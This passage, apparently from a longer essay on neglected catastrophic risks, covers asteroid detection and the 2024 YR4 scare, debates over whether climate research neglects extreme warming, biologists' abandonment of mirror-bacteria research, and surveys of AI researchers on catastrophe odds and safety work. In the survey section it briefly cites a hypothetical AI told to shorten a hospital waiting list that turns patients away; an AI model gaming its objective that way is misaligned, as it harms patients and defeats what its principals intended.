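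The allies also disagreed about defences. At a conference in Erice, Sicily, in 1993, Teller pressed for nuclear tests on real asteroids, while nearly everyone else thought building and testing defences could wait. The astronomer Carl Sagan feared that anyone able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Yet Teller and Sagan both supported a search, as Morrison recalls in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth*. In October 1997 President Clinton vetoed money for space-based missile-defence research that backers had presented as asteroid defence, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*.

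There is stronger evidence that the military helped with the search itself. A programme at Lincoln Laboratory, which does defence research, made more than half of the world's near-Earth discoveries in mid-1998, and the Air Force worked with NASA on another programme. Military officials also helped find money for telescopes. The alliance probably made the search faster and cheaper, but the weapons laboratories did not get the nuclear tests Teller wanted. The Center for Public Integrity (2013) still found enthusiasm at Los Alamos two decades later, and described one researcher's proposal to test an asteroid-destroying missile, with a dummy warhead, for about $500 million.

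### A 3 per cent chance in 2025

On 27 January 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The warning procedure was more than a decade old, but nobody had needed it before. The estimate later passed 3 per cent before falling. Parolari (2026) reports in *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* that for a while there was also a 4.3 per cent chance of a collision with the Moon.

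An estimate can rise like this even if the asteroid is going to miss. If its possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earths long, all equally likely, and the Earth is somewhere on it, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Usually, further observations then shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

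Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out any impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years, according to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026). The asteroid is about 61 metres wide and spins about once every 19 minutes.

An asteroid of that size could devastate a city but not the world. Morrison and colleagues put the average death toll of a Tunguska-like explosion at 14,000, so a 3 per cent chance of impact gives an expected loss of about 420 lives, although the real figure would depend heavily on where the asteroid fell. The expected loss from undiscovered large asteroids was once several times that every year, and NASA spent less than $2 million a year looking for them. A named object with a possible impact date attracts attention that a statistical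 average does not. It can also attract ridicule. *Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the geekoisie*, published in The Spectator in 2025, mocked a "Chicken Little lobby" that wanted public money for space.

The warning network's 1 per cent rule determines only when to notify governments, and astronomers keep observing asteroids whose chance of impact is far lower. In December 2026 the European Space Agency's risk list contained 2,221 objects with some chance of hitting the Earth, however small. One of the newest, 2026 WM3, joined the list at the end of November because of a possible impact in 2045, and its estimated chance of hitting was already falling before the month ended.

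## Whether climate research neglects extreme warming

Climate science has had steady funding and thousands of researchers for decades, whereas astronomers spent years asking for a few million dollars to search for asteroids. A lack of researchers therefore can't explain any neglect of the worst climate outcomes. Some researchers argue that climate studies concentrate on the modest warming governments are aiming for and neglect rises of 3 °C or more above pre-industrial temperatures. Others reply that the field has been preoccupied with an extreme future that was never likely. Both sides have supported their case by counting different words in the same reports.

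### Counting degrees

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, counted how often each temperature in degrees Celsius appeared in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. They covered the main volumes of its fifth assessment, from 2013 and 2014, and its special reports up to 2020. They compared each temperature's frequency in the reports with its probability if carbon dioxide in the air reached 550 or 700 parts per million. Governments' stated policies would lead to about 550, and many scenarios with little climate policy pass 700 by 2100.

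If carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more would have about a two-thirds chance of happening, but it accounted for just over 10 per cent of the mentions of temperature rises in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Warming of 6 °C or more would have a 10 per cent chance but accounted for less than 1 per cent of the mentions. More than half of the mentions were of 1.5 °C, partly because governments had asked the panel for a special report on that figure. Even without the special report, the mentions matched the probabilities only if carbon dioxide stopped at about 550 parts per million.

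Many of the mentions had nothing to do with global warming. The fifth assessment's volume on impacts mentions 8 °C three times, once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the temperature that suits salmon. Because of such false matches, the shortage of work on high temperatures is probably even larger than it appears from the counts. Counting mentions also doesn't measure how much research was done, since an author may write "1.5 °C" ten times just to discuss the target. Jehn and colleagues found a similar pattern in two databases of research papers, but with too many false matches to give firm numbers. Their probabilities come from a single 2015 estimate of the warming that each concentration would eventually cause, and that warming could take until well after 2100.

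The probability of a level of warming is a doubtful guide to how much research it deserves. If a rise of 6 °C had a 10 per cent chance and would do ten times as much damage as a smaller rise with a 60 per cent chance, it would contribute more to the expected loss. But governments are also deciding how hard to try to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 °C, and research that informs that decision may be worth more than research on an outcome everybody already wants to avoid.

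Jehn (2022), in *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, extended the count back to the panel's first assessment. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally often, but the fifth and sixth mentioned the lower ones much more. In the sixth, only 14 per cent of mentions were above 2 °C, and 1.5 °C alone made up 49 per cent, or 45 per cent without the special report. This time the researchers checked 60 random mentions of each temperature. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the mentions of temperatures up to 4 °C referred to global warming, compared with 10 to 40 per cent for higher temperatures.

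The timing suggests that scientists studied, or at least wrote about, what policymakers were asking about. Governments adopted the 2 °C goal in 2010, and the focus of the fifth assessment shifted towards 2 °C. They added the hope of 1.5 °C in the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the focus of the sixth assessment shifted further, towards 1.5 °C.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists' values lead them to understate alarming results. Scientists prize restraint and detachment, and a dramatic finding stirs emotions that feel unprofessional, so they demand stronger evidence for it than for a dull one. Their careers also depend on their colleagues' trust, and they lose more of it by exaggerating a danger than by underestimating one. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

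They first cite the record of past projections. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than models had suggested. But the IPCC's first assessment projected more warming than occurred, and later temperature projections were about right.

They also describe a case in which scientists did sound an alarm. In February 1992, NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf to serve an environmental agenda, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". The affair resembles the cautionary tales from which American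 drug researchers learned which subjects to avoid. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, later told Brysse that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports.

Another case is the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia if it broke up. Before the IPCC's fourth assessment in 2007, satellites and field teams had found parts of it changing much faster than models predicted. The scientists who wrote the assessment did not trust the models and had no agreed alternative, so they left any further acceleration out of their projected rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, and explained why. Several scientists soon published estimates of up to 2 metres. Some who had worked on the assessment told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the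 time, which may be true.

Political attacks could explain much of this caution, so Brysse and colleagues looked at a debate without them, over whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. No industry had a stake in the answer, yet many geologists resisted the idea because it was so dramatic. One palaeontologist said his colleagues preferred whichever explanation caused "minimum astonishment".

These cases make the bias plausible, but they are few, and the researchers chose them to illustrate it. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, told Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Berg was criticising a newspaper article that accused scientists of getting climate change badly wrong, a stronger charge than Brysse and colleagues make.

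Restraint in reporting a danger is also different from failing to study it. The omission in 2007 didn't stop scientists from working on the ice sheet, and may have encouraged them to. Restraint doesn't easily explain the shift that Jehn found either, because scientists presumably valued it just as much in 1990, when the IPCC gave high and low temperatures similar coverage.

### A research agenda for catastrophe

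Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argued that the neglect goes beyond high temperatures. They asked whether climate change could kill a quarter of humanity within years or decades, about the same toll that Morrison, Chapman and Slovic used to define a global asteroid catastrophe. They blamed the neglect on the Paris targets, the culture of least drama and the difficulty of the work. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 (9 per cent) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of wider breakdowns involving migration, famine or conflict. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports had been about catastrophic climate change.

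They proposed four lines of research:

- how the Earth would behave under extreme warming over the long term, including whether it could cause mass extinctions
- how warming could lead to mass death, above all through famine, extreme weather, war and diseases spread by insects and other carriers
- how fragile societies are, and how one failure could set off others
- how to combine all this with other dangers, such as nuclear war, in a single assessment.

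Food supply illustrates why Kemp and colleagues think separate studies aren't enough. They cite an estimate that the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production in the four largest maize-growing regions rises from 7 per cent at 2 °C of warming to 86 per cent at 4 °C. Agricultural models can produce such a figure, but they don't show whether governments would then ban exports, how many people would starve or whether a hungry country would attack its neighbour. The researchers suggest adapting the models that economists built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis and testing them against standard disaster scenarios.

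### A worst case used as a forecast

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes, but denied that extreme futures get too little attention. They counted mentions of emissions scenarios, the assumptions about future pollution that scientists feed into climate models. In the IPCC's two most recent volumes on impacts, about half of the mentions were of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, two versions of the most extreme scenario.

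The RCP8.5 emissions scenario assumed that coal use would grow fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, the scenario's creators meant it to be higher than about 90 per cent of the available scenarios without climate policy, and attached no likelihood to it. Other scientists took it for "business as usual", partly because energy modellers and climate modellers communicated poorly. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop using this worst case as the most likely outcome.

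The climate scientist Michael Mann criticized their article from the opposite direction to the attacks on NASA. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), he also complained that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. Brysse and colleagues had known of no comparable case of environmentalists or the political left attacking scientists for too little drama. Mann's complaint is only a mild example, but it suggests that scientists can also be criticized for being reassuring.

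Burgess and colleagues thought that a more realistic high scenario would bring 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100 and cost roughly 2 to 15 per cent of world output. Even under pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can do harm, as when exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to China's one-child policy and to forced sterilisation in several countries. They feared that more work on implausible disasters would crowd out research on more likely futures.

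In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues answered that an emissions scenario is not a study of catastrophe. Disaster could also come from an unexpectedly strong response by the climate, from severe impacts, from fragile societies or from people's reactions. If each of these five factors, including emissions, had a separate 1 per cent chance of producing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

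1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05.

The 1 per cent figures are invented, and very high emissions are catastrophic only if something else follows from them. The sum shows only that small chances add up. The broader objection is still sound, and it also applies to the economic forecasts, which Kemp and colleagues consider too flawed to rely on for extreme cases.

### Why both counts can be right

Suppose an agronomist estimates maize yields in 2090 under RCP8.5, which implies about 4.3 °C of warming by the end of the century. If an IPCC report discussed her paper, Burgess and colleagues' count would include the discussion as attention to an extreme future. Jehn's count would omit it if the discussion named the scenario but gave no temperature. Kemp and colleagues could still fairly say that nobody had studied any resulting famine. Researchers can therefore overuse an unlikely emissions scenario while neglecting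 its worst consequences. Counts of AI safety papers are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Perceived probability doesn't explain this pattern well. Scientists wrote a great deal about RCP8.5, which its developers had never called likely, although many of those scientists mistook it for a forecast. Convenience probably mattered more. Climate models take so much computing time that modelling centres can simulate only a few scenarios, and researchers in other fields use the results. An agronomist can download temperatures for RCP8.5, but there is no standard dataset on the collapse of governments. The effects of warming are also easier to distinguish from natural variation in extreme scenarios, so studying them takes fewer model runs than studying mild ones.

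### The new scenarios of 2026

In April 2026 the group that designs the standard scenarios dropped SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, called its emissions implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, replied that high warming is still possible. They give these preliminary estimates for 2100:

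| New scenario | Median warming | Likely extremes (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium: current policies continue | 2.8 °C | 2.1 to 3.7 °C |
| High: governments undo current policies | 3.3 °C | 2.5 to 4.4 °C |

In the medium scenario, the chance of 4 °C or more is about 2 per cent. If that is right, the very small number of IPCC mentions of 6 °C no longer looks like an obvious mistake, at least for this century. Relative to likelihood, the biggest gap is in research on the warming we should expect, just above the official targets. On current policies the world has about a 95 per cent chance of passing 2.1 °C, but 86 per cent of the temperatures mentioned in the latest assessment were 2 °C or lower.

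The new plans should help with one part of Kemp and colleagues' agenda. Most earlier projections stopped at 2100, but Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modellers to continue every scenario to at least 2150 and two of them to 2500, partly to study ice sheets and other changes that may be irreversible. Longer runs matter for studying tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change becomes abrupt or hard to reverse. Kemp and colleagues cite a model in which about 2 °C of warming commits the West Antarctic ice sheet to irreversible loss, which would continue long after 2100. Most of the new runs will also calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, which allows for the possibility that forests and oceans absorb less of it as the world warms.

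The scenarios will be much less help in studying social collapse. In all of them, Van Vuuren and colleagues assume that climate change does no damage to the economy or the population, and they leave other researchers to calculate the damage afterwards. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most in the high scenarios. Society in the "High" scenario therefore keeps burning fuel through more than 3 °C of warming as if its harvests and cities were unharmed. The results will feed into the next IPCC report, which is expected in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*.

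## Biologists who stopped building mirror bacteria

Unlike climate scientists, who study a danger that other people create, the biologists who hoped to build mirror bacteria would have created one themselves. By the end of 2024, several of them had given up the idea and were asking everyone else to do the same, although no mirror bacterium existed.

### A cell with the opposite handedness

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA and RNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution can't produce one, because it works in small steps and a cell with only a few reversed molecules would function badly or die. A laboratory might build one someday, but Adamala, Agashe and colleagues thought this was probably at least a decade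 away (*Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024).

On its own, a mirror bacterium should behave like any other bacterium. The danger comes from its contact with ordinary life. Living things mostly recognise one another's molecules by shape, and the mirror image of a molecule usually doesn't fit where the original would. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it.

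Immune systems might fail for the same reason. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Then he considered that the body must first detect an invader, using cells whose receptors are themselves handed and so might never respond. The body also has to cut the invader's proteins into pieces, and its enzymes struggle to cut mirror proteins. McCarty and Moorhouse report in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that mice injected with mirror proteins made no detectable antibodies against them, although mice did make antibodies against the normal versions.

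Bacteria often get into the blood. In one study, 40 per cent of people had some in their bloodstream after flossing, and their immune systems quickly removed them. If the immune system can't do that, even a normally harmless species could kill, and it might kill a wide range of animals and plants.

Researchers inferred all of this from separate molecules and from people and animals with damaged immune systems. As far as anyone knows, no mirror cell has ever lived, so biologists have no natural record to consult like the one the particle physicists had in the Moon.

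### From a grant to a warning

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund. One favourite was to build mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass recalls (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

The NSF paid for a first attempt that year. Accounts differ on whether the grant was $3 million or $4 million. The award record, copied on Grantome, shows $2,814,014 going to the University of California San Diego for the four years to August 2023. The university's announcement, *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* (Dillon), gives $4 million and lists five researchers at five institutions. *The Doomsday Organism* (Zadeh) describes several grants that add up to about $4 million, so the lower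 figure is probably San Diego's part of the total.

The researchers had promised to assess the risks of mirror life, and a sociologist was to lead an ethics panel, but they missed the main danger. One of the five, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, says biosecurity experts asked whether her team had considered what would happen if a cell escaped or infected someone. The team hadn't, according to *Scientists fear microscopic 'mirror life' could wipe out humanity* (2025). Glass remembers no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist at the 2019 meeting.

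As early as 1992, two chemists at Purdue University warned in a letter to *Science* that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and urged anyone planning to make it to think about this first. Hardly anyone followed up on the letter for a quarter of a century. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says the argument was almost purely theoretical 20 years ago, because a mirror microbe seemed so far beyond what chemists could make.

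The money to investigate the risk came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began paying for research on biosecurity, including mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt grew alarmed, and in February 2022 he described his reasoning to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then described it to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he trusted. Each found something new in it, and none could reassure him.

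Relman and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak gathered a group, including Adamala, to look for an argument that mirror life would not wipe out humanity. From late 2023 they asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that it would. Glass joined in early 2024, after discussing the arguments with Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy. He says he began to feel ill when he realised where 20 years of his work might lead. Adamala changed her mind more slowly, and she told Zadeh that nobody had ordered her to stop.

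In December 2024 the group published its warning in *Science* under 38 names, along with a 299-page technical report. Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even weakened ones that depend on laboratory food, because other people could remove the safeguards fairly easily once such a cell existed. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on most other work with mirror molecules.

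Most of the 38 signatories say they were sceptical at first, which makes their agreement more persuasive. But the list includes only people who were willing to sign, so it doesn't show how many of the experts they consulted remained unconvinced. The *Science* article also didn't estimate the probability of the catastrophe.

The researchers' beliefs changed before their plans did, as one would expect if perceived danger was driving their choice of problem. The timing also made it easier to act on those beliefs, because the San Diego award was due to end in August 2023, before the joint review had properly begun. The team was mostly giving up a future project rather than money it already had.

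### Meetings, funders and the position in late 2026

The authors had promised further discussion, and much followed. In early 2025, participants at the Spirit of Asilomar conference in California signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. In June, more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, according to Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*. Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025) describes the Manchester conference that September, which covered synthetic cells more generally.

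The US National Academies held a workshop in the same month at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that several of the scientists had helped to found. The Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the technical questions that participants considered open, including how to detect a mirror cell at all. Organisers planned the next large meeting for Singapore in September 2026, to discuss where the limits should lie.

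Funders have mostly heeded the warning. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other funders in the United States have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. The British government's research funder only added mirror biology to a list of subjects open to misuse, Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but in February 2026 there was no sign of one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed, because he thought a ban on directly trying to create mirror life was an uncontroversial place to start.

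A moratorium might not hold anyway. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, points to an American pause on risky virus experiments that ended in 2017. A batch of papers appeared as soon as it ended, which suggested to her that the work had continued during the pause. She would rather rely on funders and journals, because scientists need both.

The scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to build a mirror bacterium. In 2025 BBC Science Focus reported that scientists could make some mirror molecules but not the complicated structures that assemble a cell's other parts, and that nobody had yet built even an ordinary living cell from scratch. Mirror organisms were still hypothetical in November 2026, when *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that it might now be possible to detect them.

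The public took little part in this. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, had expected an outcry when the warning appeared and was shocked that there wasn't one. The asteroid search needed years of lobbying and benefited from headlines. These biologists stopped without a focusing event, probably because they weren't asking anyone for much money.

### How real the danger is, and what limits would cost

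Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond the reach of present-day science. He objects less to a ban on making them than to limits on research that might lead to them. His laboratory has spent a decade working towards a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins. It could produce mirror proteins for use as drugs, which last longer because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome would still be a long way from a living cell.

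Adamala would draw the line here because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Glass agrees that a mirror ribosome would shorten the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years. As a compromise, Fady suggests letting scientists use mirror ribosomes outside cells if they promise never to put them into one. That would keep most of the medical benefit, but it depends on everyone keeping the promise, including people who learn the method later.

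Zhu has an obvious stake in the answer. But Michael Kay signed the warning even though his laboratory at the University of Utah had also aimed to make a mirror ribosome, as a step towards a whole mirror organism. Having something to lose therefore doesn't fully explain which side a researcher takes.

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts the danger itself. He thinks mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones because they couldn't use most of the same food. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, replies that there are enough nutrients with no handedness, and that slow growth is no protection if the cells hardly ever die. Suppose that every 100 natural bacteria in a pond produce 100 new cells a day and lose 100, so that their numbers stay level. If 100 mirror bacteria produce only 20 and lose 10, their numbers grow by 10 per cent a day. Over two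 years of continuous growth, a single cell would have

e^(0.1 × 730) ≈ 5 × 10³¹

descendants, more than all the bacteria on Earth. McCarty and Moorhouse give a similar figure. It assumes that the food never runs out, though, which is the point Ellington disputes. So the sum does show that a slow-growing microbe can be dangerous, but we'd still need to know how much a mirror one could find to eat.

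Other critics note that some sugars on cell surfaces already exist in both left- and right-handed forms and that immune systems can recognise both, which is a good reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would go completely undetected. But Adamala and colleagues claim only that immune responses would probably be much weaker. McCarty and Moorhouse think it unlikely that every animal species would die out, though a plague that some species survived would still be a catastrophe.

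Scientists could settle part of this without building anything dangerous, by testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules. Fady thinks these tests would not be hard for anyone with a laboratory and funding.

Ellington ranks mirror life about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, and asks why it should get attention and money so soon after a real pandemic. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, thinks it distracts from measurable threats. This objection would be strong against a large research programme, but it is weaker against a decision not to build mirror bacteria, which costs very little and leaves the money free for work on pandemics.

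### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had stopped their own work once before. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacterium got out, and Berg postponed the experiment. The biosecurity experts later asked Adamala a similar question.

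By 1974 many laboratories could join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. That July, Berg and ten colleagues, as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards. The riskiest experiments stayed off limits, and the US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in June 1976.

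The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that Asilomar, which scientists now often remember as a model of self-control, was "incredibly messy and human". He said that there were Nobel laureates on both sides and that the participants got down to writing guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against the restrictions. He complained that his colleagues were delaying research over dangers they could not measure, and said he would rather eat the bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog. The feared epidemics never came. In the late 1970s researchers gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Many biologists concluded that they had overestimated the danger, and the authorities gradually relaxed the rules.

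Watson seems to have been right about the danger, since thousands of laboratories have since used the technique without the harm people had feared. Eminent biologists can therefore be wrong when they raise an alarm about their own field, and they could be wrong about mirror bacteria too. But Berg's generation could test their fears gradually, starting with weakened bacteria in secure laboratories, whereas Esvelt and his colleagues fear that nobody could reverse even the first escape of mirror bacteria.

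### Why they could stop

The pause on recombinant DNA research was short partly because the technique was useful straight away and many laboratories were waiting to use it. The benefits of mirror bacteria were small and distant. They might have made mirror drugs more cheaply, but chemists can already make such molecules in other ways. Researchers were drawn largely by the challenge. Adamala says that if her team could make a mirror cell, they could make anything.

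The researchers had so little to lose by stopping that they didn't have to agree on how likely the disaster was. If a mirror bacterium had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, which is a lot to risk for a slightly cheaper drug. Someone who put the chance at one in ten would reach the same decision. The exact probability would matter more to a scientist deciding whether to spend a career on the risk, because that scientist would be giving up much more.

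The small number of people involved also helped. Four of the five researchers named in the San Diego announcement signed the warning, along with Glass, George Church and Craig Venter, who had spent decades on synthetic life. Younger biologists in the field would have worried about these people's opinions, so the signatories could make it respectable to stop. An outsider probably could not have done so. The 1992 letter had raised the same danger without much effect.

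The biologists also avoided the usual setbacks of changing subject. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life* reports that Adamala still works on ordinary synthetic cells, which use many of the same skills and offer much the same challenge. Giving up the project also led to an article in *Science* for her and her colleagues, which is unusual for an abandoned project. AI researchers who come to fear their own field can leave it too, but the work will go on without them because so many companies profit from it.

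Very few people study mirror bacteria full time. Esvelt worked on the subject alongside other biosecurity projects, and most of the 38 authors have laboratories devoted to something else. Biologists may have removed the most likely source of the risk for now, but they would appear to be neglecting it if effort were measured by the number of specialists. Some of the remaining work is cheap and does look neglected. More than a year after the warning, Fady's centre was still offering grants to find out whether an immune system would detect a mirror bacterium.

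## What AI researchers say in surveys about catastrophe and about safety work

The biologists who stopped working on mirror bacteria gave up so little that they didn't have to agree on the odds of a disaster. An AI researcher who changes direction gives up more, so the odds should matter more to the decision. Since 2016, several teams have asked AI researchers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, what they think of safety research, and what worries them about AI.

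### A median of 5 per cent

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered each person $50. They asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

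The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in all three surveys, but the mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. The mean can fall while the median stays the same if only the highest answers change. For example, if five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 54 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 14. If the highest answer drops to 29 per cent, the mean falls to 9 and the median stays at 5. In the real surveys, the share of researchers who gave at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

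About 68 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Seniority made little difference, and the median estimate was the same in universities and in industry, although people in industry have a larger financial stake in the technology.

Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent for AI causing this at any time, 5 per cent for AI causing it within the next 100 years, and 10 per cent for people causing it by failing to control advanced AI. The third outcome can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered each question,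 so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mismatch suggests that the figures are rough.

In 2019, another team asked 524 researchers almost the same question about long-run outcomes. These researchers had published at two of the conferences that Grace also used, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a little less stable than it looks from Grace's three surveys.

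### Important, difficult and no more valuable than other work

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that a very capable AI system could follow its instructions to the letter and still not do what people wanted. A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list, for example, might turn patients away. Grace and colleagues summarised this argument for AI researchers and asked them how important the problem was, how hard it was and how valuable it would be to work on today, compared with other problems in AI.

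In 2023, 41 per cent of respondents called it a very important problem, and another 13 per cent put it among the most important in the field. Some 36 per cent thought it harder than other problems, and 21 per cent thought it much harder. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

These answers are consistent. If a field has 100 researchers and ten problems, everyone can agree that all ten problems are very important while only ten people work on each. Some respondents may also have thought it was too early to start. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, then 24 years away. Waiting is easier to defend on that schedule than if they had expected such machines by 2030.

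The answers about safety research in general look more like an admission of neglect. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. In 2016, 49 per cent of respondents thought society should give it more priority, rising to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023.

But the 70 per cent were answering a question about society, and a researcher can want governments to pay for more safety work while expecting other people to do it. The definition of safety work is also broad enough to include work on fake videos or biased hiring software, so we can't assume that they were all thinking of catastrophe.

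The rise in support for safety research from 49 to 70 per cent is hard to explain by perceived probability. The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome didn't change over those seven years, and between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell while support rose slightly. Respondents also considered Russell's problem more important than respondents did in 2016. Perhaps the subject had become more respectable, or AI's everyday harms had become easier to see. The 2016 figure comes from only 167 people, but a gap of 21 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

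None of this shows whether people who give higher odds of catastrophe are more likely to work on the risk. Grace and colleagues compared the odds respondents gave by seniority, region, type of employer and how much they had thought about the subject, but not by whether they did safety research.

### The one thing that worries them most

In summer 2024, a University College London team asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of the 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 included an answer to this question, and the team sorted those answers into categories by hand. The largest were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 per cent, and existential risk for 3.4 per cent.

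This 3 per cent can't be compared directly with Grace's 5 per cent, because it is a share of people and Grace's figure is a probability. If 100 researchers all put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent, and all thought it 90 per cent likely that AI would fill the next election with false stories, all 100 might honestly name the false stories as their greatest worry. None of them would then name existential risk, even though each gave extinction a 5 per cent chance.

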